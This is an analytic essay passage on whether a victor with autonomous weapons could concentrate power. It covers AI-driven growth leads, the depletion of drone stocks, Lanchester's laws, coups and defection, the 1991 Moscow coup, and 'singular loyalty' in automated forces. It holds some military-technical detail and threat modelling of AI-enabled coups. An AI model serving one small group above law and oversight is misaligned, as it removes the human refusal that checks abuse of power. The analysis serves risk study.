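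The American nuclear monopoly ended on August 29, 1949, when the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in Kazakhstan. The CIA had thought 1953 the most likely year. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the American bomb programme, and other spies had given the Soviets details of the design, and the first Soviet device closely copied the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. Copying was much quicker than inventing, as it had been when the old naval powers declined.

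Unlike the United States after 1945, a victor with a large stock of autonomous weapons would not depend on soldiers who might demonstrate to be sent home. If the machines could hold ground, it would also not have to choose between destroying an enemy city and leaving it alone. It would still have to worry about someone passing its designs to a rival, as Klaus Fuchs passed atomic bomb designs to the Soviet Union.

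### Whether AI could make a lead grow

Rivals have usually caught up because the leader's economy grew no faster than theirs, and often more slowly. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the work people can, might change that. It presents its conclusions as speculative and tentative.

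In recent history economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every thirty years. When two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio of their sizes stays the same. An economy that is one year ahead of another on this path therefore stays about 2.3 percent larger.

AGI could make growth accelerate, because a country could turn its output into machines that do the work of people, and those machines would produce more output. Forethought models this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. This equals 1/(k(T − t)), where T = 1/(kY₀) is the date at which output would become infinite. A country that starts out larger has an earlier T and grows faster throughout.

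If one country follows this curve a year ahead of another, the leader's output is proportional to 1/(T − t) and the follower's to 1/(T − t + 1), so the ratio between them is 1 + 1/(T − t). The ratio is 1.2 when the leader is five years from T, 2 when it is one year away, and 13 when it is one month away.

There is a loose precedent in economic history. Income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, according to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*. Britain industrialised first and Mali never caught up, although Japan and South Korea, which also started late, did.

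A great war could create a lead much longer than one year. Take two equal economies, each five years from T. War destroys half of the winner's economy and 90 percent of the loser's, leaving the winner ten years from T and the loser fifty. The winner is now five times as large. Under equal exponential growth it would stay five times as large, and if the phoenix factor held, the loser would return to near its old position in about twenty years. On the accelerating curve, however, the winner is nine times as large after five years and 41 times after nine.

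This calculation is reliable only if growth depends on current output alone. It leaves out surviving engineers and skilled workers, and the defeated countries in Organski and Kugler's study recovered because they still had these people.

Every economy eventually runs short of energy, materials or useful discoveries, and its growth slows. If both countries face the same limits, a follower one year behind will reach them about a year after the leader. The leader's advantage would then be enormous but short, like the atomic monopoly. It would last only if the leader used it to disarm the follower or to take something that could not be shared. Forethought suggests the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. A country that claimed most of the solar system during its lead might stay ahead permanently.

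Growth may slow well before that. A 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation, concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain. Its reasons for doubt included diminishing returns to research and the possibility that a few tasks nobody can automate would hold up everything else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a stronger prediction, that AI will produce a century of technical progress in less than ten years. But it predicts this pace mainly in fields where researchers can rely on reasoning or simulation, and slower gains where they have to wait for expensive physical experiments. Weapons factories seem closer to the second case.

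Trade makes it even harder for one country to outgrow the rest. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if every country had AGI, the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To leave the rest behind, a country or bloc needs more than half of world output. Forethought thinks this is possible, since Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would put the United States at about 70 percent. (This figure is only right if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of US output to everyone else's, because eight times a quarter share would be 200 percent.) A victor whose rivals were devastated might already have more than half of world output when the war ended.

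No country makes everything it needs, however. The chip industry depends on specialised machines and materials from many countries, and Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut everyone's output to a third of its earlier level. A great war could also destroy suppliers, and no deal would restore them quickly.

Forethought's greatest doubt is about diffusion, the spread of technology to countries that did not invent it. Spies steal designs, engineers take products apart to learn how they work, and competitors learn from published results what is possible. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying and improving on American training methods. A leading country would also want to sell its AI abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. The first generation of advanced robots might therefore come from Germany, even if their software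 was American.

Blocking these exports would mean giving up profitable sales and policing the many companies that want to make them. Forethought is unsure whether a leading country would make the effort. It thinks the most likely case is the United States and its allies extending their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. It also considers a small group that had seized power, which could run the government and much of the economy through obedient AI systems and block the exports. The two kinds of concentration could therefore reinforce each other, because control by a small group at home would make it easier to keep a lead abroad.

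A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks diffusion would fade by itself. The commenter argues that once AI systems do all the sensitive research, no human will know the secrets well enough to leak them, so even a small nation with a long enough head start could outgrow everybody. Leaving the research to AI might well have stopped Klaus Fuchs from passing on atomic bomb secrets, but it wouldn't stop a rival from capturing a robot and taking it apart.

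In the same comment, the claim holds only if nobody attacks the leader or imposes a very strong embargo, and Forethought sets military intervention aside. Military intervention may be the most important obstacle in practice. A rival that expects to be half the leader's size next year and a thirteenth soon afterwards has a strong reason to act now, by sabotaging power stations, bombing chip plants or hacking data centres. These are large, fixed targets, and the attacker only has to delay the leader long enough to catch up.

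A great war could remove this obstacle by leaving nobody able to carry out such an attack. But this would help the winner only if its own chip plants and power stations survived the war, and they would be among the enemy's best targets.

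## How weapons stocks are replaced, worn out and overtaken

A victor that loses its factories still has whatever weapons survived the war. But those weapons break, age and fall behind what others build, so the lead they give is temporary. A short equation gives a rough estimate of how long it lasts.

### The stock equation

Let S be the number of usable weapons this month, I the number that production adds each month, and d the fraction that use, ageing and obsolescence remove each month. Next month's stock is then

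S(next month) = (1 − d)S + I

The stock stops changing when monthly losses, dS, equal monthly production, I, which happens at S = I/d. If a state makes 100,000 drones a month and loses 10 percent of its stock each month, its stock therefore settles at one million. A stock of two million would fall to the same level, because the state would at first lose 200,000 drones a month and make only 100,000.

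If production stops, a starting stock of S₀ falls to S₀(1 − d)ᵗ after t months, where d is the share lost each month. At a 10 percent loss rate, half of the million drones are gone in under seven months, and about 72 percent in a year. At 2 percent, losing half takes nearly three years.

The equation also shows when a rival with a factory catches up. Suppose a commander holds a million drones and can't make more, while a rival starts with none and makes 20,000 a month. If both lose 10 percent of their drones a month, the rival overtakes the commander after 17 months, when each has about 167,000. If both lose 2 percent, it takes 34 months. Even doubling the commander's initial stock to two million would delay this by less than six months at the 10 percent loss rate.

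All of this treats d as constant, which it isn't. Much of the loss depends on how often the owner chooses to fire.

### How fast real stocks turn over

Some of the best public figures on a large drone stock come from HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence service. In October 2026 it put Russia's reserve of Gerans, long-range attack drones derived from Iran's Shahed, at about 6,200, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes*. Russia was building about 4,000 jet-powered drones and 2,000 of the standard piston-engine model each month, so the reserve was roughly one month's output. If the reserve was steady, d was close to 100 percent, almost all of it from use, since a Geran destroys itself on impact.

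These estimates come from Russia's enemy, and others differ. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled* gives a reserve of about 10,000 piston-engine drones alone, and only 2,000 new jet drones a month. At the production rate HUR estimates, Russia would take five months to build a reserve of piston-engine drones that size.

Russia's missile stocks turn over much more slowly. HUR estimates that Russia has more than 600 Onyx missiles but built only about 55 in the first seven months of 2026, so the stock equals more than six years of production. Russia also has over 450 Kalibr cruise missiles and makes 29 a month. Ukraine shoots down so many Kalibrs that Russia now puts most of the new ones into reserve instead of firing them.

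A commander without a factory could ration his weapons in the same way. As long as the threat of using his drones kept people obedient, he would lose them only to age and obsolescence. He would run down his stock quickly only if people repeatedly defied him.

### Batteries, spare parts, jamming and software

Drones deteriorate even in storage. Their lithium batteries lose capacity faster in a hot store or at full charge, but should last for years in a cool store at half charge. Motors, propellers and cameras break during patrols and training. Without a supplier, mechanics take parts from other drones, so the number that can fly falls faster than the number in the hangar. A loss of 1 or 2 percent a month seems a reasonable guess for a well-kept stock that rarely flies.

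Jamming makes drones useless without damaging them. A jammer can drown out the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but not a signal sent through a fibre-optic cable. By September 2025 Russia was making over 50,000 cable-guided drones a month, according to the Russian magazine article *Более 50 тыс. дронов КВН производится в России каждый месяц* (Сухоруков, 2025). An autonomous weapon doesn't need a link to a pilot, so jamming should affect it less, though a false satellite signal could still send it off course.

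Outdated software is a bigger problem for autonomous weapons. Boyd explains in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence to Modern Weaponry* (Boyd, Conn and Trabucco, 2025) that an AI model makes more mistakes the more its input differs from its training data. If a drone learned to recognise trucks from last year's pictures, opponents can deliberately cause mistakes by hanging nets and branches on their trucks. The drones' owner then has to collect new pictures, retrain the model and load it into every drone. Someone who inherited the weapons without the engineers might be unable to do any of this.

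### Adaptation in the war in Ukraine

Countermeasures can make a weapons stock less useful much faster than rust does. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes one such contest in 2026. Russia began the year by expanding production of its long-range drones. Ukraine responded with interceptors, small drones that chase and destroy other drones. Interceptor sorties rose by nearly 55 percent from February to March, and by May the interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones of various types. Russia launched 2,500 drones in one week that month, but its attacks then declined noticeably.

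Russia responded with jet drones. It launched about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and the share of drones that Ukraine shot down began to fall. The jet models fly at 400 to 500 kilometres an hour, which leaves machine-gun crews on the ground very little time to fire. Ukraine then had to refine a new kind of interceptor and mass-produce it.

Each swing took two or three months. A commander who had stored 10,000 piston-engine drones in February would have found them much less useful by May, although they all still flew. Russia's response took far longer to prepare than to deploy, and it was ready in June because the work had started years earlier. Russia needed about two and a half years to go from testing jet drones to making 3,000 a month, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000*.

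The old drones also kept some of their value. Russia still builds the piston model because it is cheap and has a long range, and launches it alongside plywood and foam decoys that draw fire. Attacks with conventional drones had picked up again by October. Obsolescence therefore seems to remove only part of a weapon's value, and mixing old weapons with new ones can restore some of what is lost.

Peacetime designs are changing quickly too. The Pentagon holds competitions called Gauntlets to choose small attack drones. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* that only 24 percent of drones in the first Gauntlet, early in 2026, flew 10 kilometres. In the second, a few months later, all 11 models that officials tested at long distance flew 15 kilometres. This comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because the second contest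 had a separate category for close-range models.

*Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar, 2026) traces how Chinese analysts spot innovations in the war in Ukraine and how China's armed forces then turn them into training, purchases and hardware.

After a great war, how quickly a ruler's weapons became obsolete would depend on who was left to invent countermeasures. If no rival had engineers or workshops, a drone from the last year of the war might remain formidable for a long time. But some countermeasures need no industry. Soldiers in Ukraine, for example, hang fishing nets over roads to catch drones.

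### Who makes how many

Governments and armies give very different production figures, and they rarely count the same things. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports the president's claim, while *Ukraine will build 5M drones in 2026. NATO must learn how* (Novelly, 2026) reports a more cautious claim by Johnny Stringer, a NATO deputy commander.

Russia's statistics office publishes growth rates but no totals (The Moscow Times, *Russia's Aircraft Output More Than Doubles as Drone Production Surges*, 2026), so the most detailed estimates come from Ukraine. Bloomberg's account, in ThePrint's *Russia’s aircraft production booms as Putin bets on drone war* (2026), cites the Ukrainian commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, on Russia's plans. A partisan repost, vg-news.ru's *Запад напуган объемом выпуска российских FPV-дронов по 15 000 аппаратов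 в день*, includes a claim by Russia's first deputy prime minister, Denis Manturov. FPV (first-person-view) drones are small drones whose pilots watch video from an onboard camera.

| Country | Figure | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 10 million drones a year, with a target of 20 million | Zelensky, July 2026 |
| Ukraine | About 5 million drones in 2026 | Stringer, July 2026 |
| Russia | 7.3 million FPV drones planned for 2026 | Syrskyi, May 2026 |
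| Russia | Capacity for over 15,000 FPV drones a day, or about 5.5 million a year | Manturov |
| Russia | About 10,000 long-range drones a month, including decoys and scouts | HUR, October 2026 |
| United States | About 30,000 small drones ordered, 60,000 more planned, over 200,000 wanted by 2027 | Pentagon, September 2026 |

Zelensky's figure is twice Stringer's, although the two appeared a day apart. Zelensky may have meant what the factories could make with full funding, and Stringer what they would actually deliver. Either figure represents enormous growth. *Ghost in the Machine* cites a 2023 estimate by the British think tank RUSI that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. At Zelensky's rate, Ukraine would replace that many in about nine hours.

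The two figures for Russian FPV drones differ less than they seem to, because one is Ukraine's estimate of a Russian plan and the other is a Russian minister's claim about capacity. Either would be roughly four to five times the 1.4 million drones of all kinds that Putin gave for 2024. Syrskyi's figure would be enough for about 17 drones a day for every kilometre of the front.

Russia has increased production of long-range drones more slowly than it intended. In January 2026 it was making 404 Shahed-type drones a day and planned to reach 1,000, according to DroneXL (2026). HUR's October figure works out at about 330 a day, including decoys. The two counts may cover different models, but both are far below Russia's target.

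All the drones that the Pentagon hopes to acquire through its programme by 2027 would equal only about ten days of Russia's planned FPV output. Deliveries began in earnest only this summer. Edwards (2026) reports in *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II* that the services had received a first batch and nearly 2,000 more drones by June.

In November the Pentagon announced that it had sent over 25,000 "autonomous" and counter-drone systems to its forces in the Middle East this year, for about $782 million. According to Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026), more than 24,000 of these are defences against drones, while only about 1,300 are one-way attack drones and some 100 are uncrewed boats and submarines. Defense Secretary Hegseth wants another $50 billion to expand drone production, according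 to Oliverio's *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026).

China's military drone output is the hardest to estimate because China does not disclose it. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* cites a consultancy's finding that China now spends more on military equipment each year than the United States, but that spending also covers ships and missiles. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) recommends studying the country's civilian drone industry for clues. China dominates that industry, and both Russia and Ukraine depend on Chinese parts. China could probably outproduce both countries if it chose to.

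### Most of these drones are not autonomous

Very few of the drones in the table are autonomous weapons as defined here. A human pilot flies each FPV drone. Some of these drones have software that takes over for the last few hundred metres, but the pilot has usually picked the target by then. A standard Geran flies to coordinates that someone entered before launch. Many of the others are decoys or scouts.

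In November 2025 Boyd said that people still piloted the drones in Ukraine because of the training-data problem. He thought a network was more likely than a drone that does everything alone. In his example, a remotely piloted drone finds a target, software at a command centre chooses a weapon, and a missile crew fires it. Such a network still involves people at several points.

Larger autonomous aircraft are coming in much smaller numbers. The US Air Force wants 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). These are jet drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. The Air Force intends to leave the decision to use lethal force to people.

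No government publishes a count of its autonomous weapons, so outsiders cannot measure how concentrated they are. The production figures still measure how many drone bodies a country can build. A piloted drone that already has a camera and a small computer might need only new software to choose its own targets. A country that makes five million drone bodies a year could then acquire a large autonomous force within months, if its army trusted the software.

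### Scarce parts and common ones

Whoever controls the supply of weapons parts can limit what everyone else builds. Only a few suppliers make some parts, but a village workshop could make others. The table is approximate, and its last column is an inference about a war that destroys most large factories.

| Input | Who makes it now | After the factories are gone |
|---|---|---|
| Frames, propellers, decoy bodies | Almost anyone with a workshop | Workshops resume within weeks |
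| Explosives, small petrol engines | Most industrial countries | Small plants resume within months |
| Electric motors, batteries | Mainly China, with smaller makers elsewhere | Survivors salvage them from vehicles and tools |
| Strong permanent magnets | China makes about nine-tenths | Salvage first; new ones need rare-earth refining |
| Simple chips | Dozens of plants in many countries | Salvage from phones and appliances for years |
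| Advanced chips | A few plants, mostly in Taiwan and South Korea | Rebuilding takes many years |
| Trained models | A few companies for the largest, many teams for small ones | Copies survive wherever someone kept them |

Salvage matters a lot for small forces. A damaged city contains millions of old phones, which have cameras, processors and radios. A group of survivors might build several thousand crude drones from these parts. It could not build five million, because the phones would all be different and someone would have to test and wire each one by hand.

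Russia's drone industry has examples from both ends of the table. Bloomberg describes how it grew from people assembling hundreds of drones in basements and garages to state contracts for tens of thousands. The Shahed-type Geran is harder to make because much of its body is carbon fibre. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) cites leaked documents from Rosatom, the state nuclear company, which describe a single carbon-fibre plant in Tatarstan that could raise Shahed-type output by 78 percent by 2029. In the meantime, Harasym and colleagues report, a Chinese state-owned company supplied 46 tonnes of raw material for the fibre early in 2026. One plant and one foreign supplier would be easy to find and bomb, unlike workshops in basements and garages.

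Unlike a weapon's other parts, a trained model can be copied at almost no cost, so bombing does not reduce the supply as long as one copy survives. A model that recognises trucks can be small enough to run on a phone chip, and a surviving team could retrain it on a few graphics processors. Software that coordinates thousands of drones is probably much rarer, and its owner can encrypt it so that a commander who captures the drones can't alter or replace it.

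If a war ruined industry everywhere, many workshops would make simple drones, while sophisticated ones would come mostly from surviving stocks. Rivals could therefore restore the size of their drone fleets long before they restored the quality.

### When numbers decide

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, worked out during the First World War how much a numerical advantage helps in battle. He described two forces, A and B, that fight until one has no weapons left. Each of A's weapons destroys B's weapons at rate a, and each of B's weapons destroys A's at rate b.

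Under his square law, every weapon can aim at any enemy weapon and moves to the next as soon as it destroys one. Each side's losses then depend only on how many enemies are shooting:

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives a(A₀² − A²) = b(B₀² − B²), where A₀ and B₀ are the starting numbers. If the drones on both sides are equally good, a force of 2,000 destroys a force of 1,000 and has √(2,000² − 1,000²), or about 1,732, drones left, which is 87 percent of its starting number.

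The linear law describes a series of duels, or fire into an area where nobody can see the targets. In an area attack, a side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting and also on how many of its own weapons are there to hit:

dA/dt = −bAB and dB/dt = −aAB

This gives a(A₀ − A) = b(B₀ − B). The same 2,000 drones now lose one for every enemy they destroy, so 1,000 remain.

Quality counts for less under the square law than under the linear law. The smaller force in this example would need weapons four times as effective to fight to a draw, instead of twice as effective. A large stock of old drones could therefore beat a smaller number of much better ones, if the old drones could still find and hit the new ones.

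Under the square law, a commander also does better by attacking rivals separately. If a commander with 2,000 drones fights two rivals with 1,000 each at the same time, all three forces are wiped out. If he fights them one at a time, he has 1,732 left after the first battle and 1,414 after the second. Under the linear law he has none left either way. So if rival commanders divided the stocks after a war and the square law held, the smaller ones would have a strong reason to combine against the largest.

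The square law should fit reusable armed drones fighting over open ground, if they share sensor data and several can attack one target. The linear law is a closer fit for combat in streets and tunnels, where only a few machines can fight at once, and for blind attacks on a wood where drones might be hiding.

Neither law describes one-way attack drones properly, because a drone that explodes is gone whether or not the enemy fires. If one in four attacks succeeds, each kill uses up four drones on average. The laws also leave out reinforcements, hiding places, the possibility that one side runs away, and surprise attacks on depots, which could destroy thousands of drones before any took off.

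The square law closely fits American losses in the 1945 battle of Iwo Jima, where the Japanese could not retreat and received no reinforcements. The laws fit the tank battle at Kursk and the fighting in the Ardennes much less well. Battles between machines might follow the equations more closely because machines don't panic, but this is speculation until two such forces fight.

### A stock without a factory

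If both sides lose 10 percent of their drones a month, the commander with a million drones and no factory has about a year before his advantage over the rival in the earlier example falls to two to one. His best time to attack is at the start, because he loses drones while he waits and the rival makes more. Attacking also uses up his drones, especially if each one works only once.

He could instead try to stop anyone else from making weapons. Large plants are easy to watch and bomb, so he might keep advanced drones out of his rivals' hands for years. He would find it much harder to stop people from building crude drones out of old phones in basements. His own drones would have to search constantly, which would wear them out faster, and each successful countermeasure would make them less useful.

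His other choice is to take a factory, which he would need people to run. Russia's arms industry is short of workers despite its automated assembly lines, and drone production has grown partly because it can recruit women more easily than heavier industries can. The people who run such a plant can slow it down or sabotage it. The commander also needs suppliers of motors, batteries and chips, who may be in somebody else's territory. A commander who has a stock of weapons but no factory seems better placed to bargain for one than to rule for long.

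Factories that run themselves would change this. Suppose such a plant makes 20,000 drones a month and the stock loses 2 percent a month. The plant could sustain a stock of a million drones for as long as materials arrived. But if it could not replace its own machinery and lost 1 percent of its capacity each month, the stock would still halve in about ten years, compared with about three years if nothing were produced.

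The limit would disappear only if machines made the machine tools, chips and power equipment, and mined and refined the materials. Nobody has an industry like that in 2026. If a small group acquired one, the size of its weapons stock at the end of the war would matter much less than how quickly its factories could build more factories. A rival with the same technology and a head start of a few months might overtake the group, however many drones the group had saved.

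## Soldiers who can refuse, and machines that replace them

Because soldiers can refuse orders or change sides, rulers have had to keep them content with pay, rank, land or a share of power. Rulers also face the guardianship dilemma, which is that a force strong enough to protect a ruler is strong enough to overthrow him. A ruler can keep the army weak, as Muammar Qaddafi did in Libya, but a weak army is little help against an invasion or a large revolt. He can also choose officers who would lose their privileges if the regime fell. In apartheid South Africa, only whites could serve in combat roles.

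Many rulers also set up presidential guards or militarized police outside the army's command. Coups against these rulers are less likely to succeed, according to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D'état*, which presents the work of political scientist Erica De Bruin. But presidential guards are armed people too, so the ruler then has to worry about them.

### When a strong army stays loyal

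McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that a general who seizes power also inherits the ruler's enemies, a problem the usual account of the dilemma leaves out. If a foreign army is about to invade, he might take power and lose the country to the invaders a month later. A serious threat can therefore keep even a powerful general loyal.

In their model, x is the general's strength, meaning his forces multiplied by his competence. The ruler's own guards have strength 1, and the outside threat has strength T. Each side's chance of winning a fight is its share of the combined strength, so the general beats the guards with probability x/(x + 1) and the outside threat with probability x/(x + T). Ruling the country is worth 1 to him, his present position is worth b, and death or prison is worth 0. Attempting a coup reduces his payoff by c.

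If he stays loyal, he can expect b · x/(x + T). If he attempts a coup, he has to win both fights and can expect [x/(x + 1)] · [x/(x + T)] − c. He therefore stays loyal when

T ≥ (x/c) · [x/(x + 1) − b − c]

If the general's strength is 4, his position is worth 0.25 and a coup lowers his payoff by 0.3, he stays loyal when the threat is at least 3.3. Against a threat of 4, loyalty is worth 0.125 to him and a coup is worth 0.1. Against a threat of 1, loyalty is worth 0.2 and a coup is worth 0.34, so he attempts one.

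Victory in a great war would push T toward zero. Loyalty would then be worth 0.25 to this general and a coup 0.5. McMahon and Slantchev's model ends once somebody has faced the threat, so applying it to the years after a victory is an inference. It suggests that a victor with a human army would be in most danger from his own generals when no foreign state could threaten him, which would give him a reason to leave some enemy undefeated.

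McMahon and Slantchev find that a ruler who knows how large a threat is can always prevent a coup by limiting what he gives the general. Problems arise when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. A ruler who underestimates the threat ends up with a loyal army that is too weak, and one who overestimates it may give the general enough to overthrow him. McMahon and Slantchev expect coups to be most likely during a long peace, when threats are easier to disagree about, and they cite research that found fewer coups during wars and crises. After a great war, the general who ran the reconnaissance drones might be the only person who knew whether a distant rival was rebuilding.

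In the model, a ruler who hires no general faces no coup, but he has to fight the outside threat with only his own competence. Autonomous weapons might let him fight as competently as a general would, without having to hire one.

An army can also fail its ruler by doing nothing. Paine (2022) points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that competent armies often survive a regime change intact, so their officers may see little reason to save the old regime from a revolt. Paine argues that a competent army is loyal only when a radical movement threatens everyone in the elite. McMahon and Slantchev miss the possibility that the army stands aside, because the general in their model always fights the outside threat and gets nothing if he loses.

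### How dictators have lost power

Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* has the best-known count of how dictators fall. It covers 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008, a category that excludes natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. Svolik could establish the cause for 303 of them.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
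|---|---|---|
| Coup | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik counts any forced removal by regime insiders as a coup, whether or not soldiers took part. The 205 therefore include Nikita Khrushchev, whom Leonid Brezhnev and other party leaders ousted in 1964. Coups are a much smaller share of all changes of leader in democracies and dictatorships together. McMahon and Slantchev cite data in which 260 coups make up nearly 9 percent of these changes between 1919 and 2004.

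Coups, uprisings and public pressure account for 267 of the 303 removals, or 88 percent. A ruler whose weapons could defeat all three would still have to fear assassins and foreign armies, though a great war might leave few foreign armies able to intervene. The 88 percent figure is only a rough guide, since some of the rulers removed in these ways would otherwise have fallen in another way.

The count leaves out dictators who died in office, including some of the most entrenched. Svolik calls rulers "established autocrats" when they are so powerful that their allies can no longer credibly threaten to replace them. Stalin became one and ruled until he died of a stroke. Svolik thinks such rulers are rare but bound to appear now and then, because allies who are unsure that a rebellion would succeed may repeatedly let a leader take a little more power. Stalin depended on millions of soldiers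 and policemen who could in principle have refused his orders. Dependence on human forces makes entrenchment harder but has not always prevented it.

### Defection by security forces

The outcome of a popular uprising also depends on what armed people do. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu called a rally in Bucharest, and the crowd of about 100,000 turned against him. He promised higher salaries, and when that failed he ordered the security forces to disperse the crowd. According to Svolik, protests then spread across the country and the army refused to keep using force. Within three days Ceaușescu was a prisoner, and soldiers shot him and his wife after a summary trial.

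Political scientists call this defection, meaning that people a regime relies on withdraw their support. Defectors need not be soldiers. Dawson College's *Changing Sides Doesn't Always Make for Transformation* (2017), a repost of a column by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, includes transport workers in the California farm workers' movement among its examples.

The main statistical evidence comes from *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a 2008 article by Maria Stephan and Chenoweth. It compared major resistance campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that 53 percent of nonviolent ones succeeded, against 26 percent of violent ones. They argued that soldiers are more likely to change sides when the people in front of them are unarmed. Insurgents who shoot at soldiers give them a reason to stick together, and a soldier who tries to surrender risks being killed by either side.

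A review in E-International Relations of their 2011 book, also titled *Why Civil Resistance Works*, cites the book's figure that defections by security forces raise a campaign's chance of success by 60 percent. That doesn't prove that defections cause success, because soldiers may also change sides when they see that the regime is about to lose.

The wider findings are now in dispute. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reproduced the book's main results on nonviolent campaigns but explained how researchers might have overlooked some cases. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, found misreported results and showed that modest changes to the statistical models removed the clear advantage of nonviolence. Chenoweth and Stephan's page for *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) now carries an erratum and corrected tables from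 April 2026. In August they answered with a working paper, listed in Chenoweth's *Data Projects*, and described the evidence as "surprisingly strong" in its title.

This dispute is mainly about whether peaceful campaigns do better than violent ones. Defections could matter a great deal even if peaceful campaigns do no better, so the 60 percent figure is best read as evidence of a strong association, though its exact size is uncertain.

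Soldiers can also be disloyal in several ways. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, found that nonviolent campaigns make soldiers more likely to shirk, criticize the regime or withdraw their support, while desertion and switching sides are more common during violent campaigns.

### Moscow, August 1991

On August 19, 1991, eight senior Soviet officials announced that they had taken power. They included the defense minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, so they formally commanded almost every armed person in the country. They had isolated President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday house in Crimea, and tanks were driving into Moscow.

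But they had not arrested Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic. He went to the republic's parliament building, climbed onto a tank outside and called for a general strike. A few tank crews came over to his side, and tens of thousands of people gathered to protect the building.

The plotters planned to storm it in the early hours of August 21. Alpha, the KGB's anti-terrorist unit, would break in after paratroopers and interior ministry troops had cleared a way through the crowd. Officers who had looked over the site warned that many people would die. Alpha's officers told their commander that they did not want to attack. General Boris Gromov of the interior ministry held his troops back, and General Pavel Grachev, who commanded the paratroopers, stalled while keeping in touch with Yeltsin's side. As each force learned that the others were not moving, it had less reason to go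 in alone.

Three young men died that night in a clash with armored vehicles in a nearby underpass, but the assault never came. In the morning the defense minister ordered the troops out of the city, and the coup collapsed.

The commanders later gave conflicting accounts, and several claimed credit for the refusal. Their conduct was mostly closer to shirking than to open mutiny, but it was enough to stop the plan, which needed all three forces to act at the same hour.

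### A model of refusal

In a simple model, an order is more likely to be carried out when fewer people in the chain of command have to comply. If an order needs 20 commanders and each independently refuses with probability 0.1, the chance that all of them comply is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If it needs only two commanders, the chance is 0.9², or 81 percent.

This assumes that the ruler needs every commander, as the plotters in Moscow needed every force, but often he needs only some of them. If any 15 of the 20 are enough, he gets them about 99 percent of the time. A ruler with a large army can therefore withstand a few scattered refusals.

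It also assumes that the commanders decide independently, which is unrealistic because they watch one another and all hear the same rumors. Suppose that five times out of six the ruler looks secure, and each commander refuses with probability 0.02. One time in six he seems to be losing, and each refuses with probability 0.5. The average chance of refusal is still 0.1, but the results are different.

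| What the ruler needs | Success if commanders decide independently | Success if they share a mood |
|---|---|---|
| All of 20 commanders | 12% | 56% |
| Any 15 of 20 | 99% | 84% |
| Both of 2 | 81% | 84% |

When commanders share a mood, a single refusal is less likely to block an order that needs all of them. But a general collapse is much more likely, because about half of them refuse together on a bad day. If an order needs any 15 of 20 commanders, a shared mood raises the ruler's chance of failure from about 1 percent to 16 percent.

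Fear usually helps the ruler, because a commander who expects everyone else to obey also expects to be shot if he refuses alone. Imitation can help either side, and small differences can decide the outcome. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this with a model of riots, and the same reasoning applies to a group of 20 commanders. If one would refuse on his own, a second after seeing one refusal, a third after seeing two, and so on, then all 20 refuse. But if the second commander needs to see two refusals instead of one, the other 19 obey and the ruler shoots the first.

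For these reasons, the 12 percent is not an estimate for a real army. The safer conclusion is that a ruler who cuts the number of people he needs from 20 to two greatly improves his odds against isolated refusals, but gains much less if the same news frightens both of them.

Machines would probably act even more alike than frightened generals. If ten thousand robots run copies of one model, they should all respond in nearly the same way to the same order in the same situation, so the ruler would face something closer to one chance of refusal than to ten thousand.

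### Automated forces and singular loyalty

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that leaders could give an automated force singular loyalty, meaning it would obey one person or small group above law and institutions. A ruler has to win and keep soldiers' allegiance, whereas engineers could build obedience into machines once and copy it to the whole force.

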